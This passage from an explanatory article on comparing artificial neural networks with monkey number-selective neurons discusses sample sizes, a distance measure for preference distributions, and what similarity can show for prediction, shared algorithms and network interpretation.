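or nearly a fifth of the curve's height. The network's curves average many more units and have little scatter of this kind. Its true curve could therefore be wrong by about 0.13 at every point and still be as close to each monkey as the monkeys are to each other.

With 50 neurons per curve, the difference expected by chance between monkeys would fall to 0.06 and the tolerated error to about 0.04. That would take 800 selective neurons in each monkey, which means recording about 2,800 neurons if 29 percent are selective, and more to reach 50 for the numbers that few neurons prefer.

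The other part would compare how many neurons prefer each number. If aₙ and bₙ are the shares of two animals' selective neurons that prefer n items, a simple distance is

D = ½ · Σ |aₙ − bₙ|

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the preferences were spread evenly over sixteen numerosities, two samples of 75 neurons from the same distribution would have an average D of about 0.25. A network with 3,601 selective units and exactly that distribution would have a D of only about 0.18 from each monkey. It would seem more like a monkey than another monkey is, simply because it has more units. To avoid this, the researcher could draw 75 network units at random, many times over, and compare each draw with the monkeys.

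Small samples make the test easier to pass, so an equivalence test would be safer. Passing would also give little evidence about learning or peaked tuning unless the test was failed by both an untrained network and a population of units whose tuning curves only rise or only fall.

### Three uses of similarity

People who compare networks with brains want different things from a match, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

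For researchers who want a tool for predicting neurons, a network is useful if it predicts responses to new stimuli of the kind they plan to use, whatever its inner workings. Researchers have used such models to design images that drive particular neurons strongly, and accurate predictions could also help develop brain–computer interfaces. Linear prediction on held-out stimuli is a suitable measure of this accuracy, and the best check is to show an animal the designed images and record the neurons' responses. The model of mouse visual cortex that Bertram and colleagues examined may serve this purpose well even though it processes stimuli differently from the mouse. The 2019 number network has not yet met the requirement of predicting responses to new stimuli, because its pooled curves describe groups of units and do not predict how any recorded neuron will respond to a new image.

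Others take similarity as evidence of a shared algorithm. A high score supports this only if systems with other algorithms would fail to reach it. Researchers therefore have to include rival models, use stimuli on which the rivals make different predictions, and vary the modelling choices that might have produced the match. Alignment patterns help by adding relations that a model must reproduce. Interventions are a more direct test. If silencing the tuned neurons impairs an ability in the animal, silencing the corresponding units should impair it in the network. The grid-like units failed that comparison, and the animal silencing data for number neurons are still missing.

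Similarity can also guide the interpretation of a network. A researcher who finds a unit with the tuning curve of a number neuron might guess that the network uses it to represent number. Even a loose resemblance is enough to justify the guess, because the researcher can test it in the network by changing the images, altering the unit's output and measuring the effect on the network's task. Feather and colleagues add that findings about a network's internal mechanisms should recur across individuals, which for networks means repeating the analysis with different random starting weights. Neural recordings do not replace these tests. Calling the unit a "number detector" because it resembles a neuron also assumes that the neuron's function is known, and for prefrontal number neurons the evidence is still mostly correlational.
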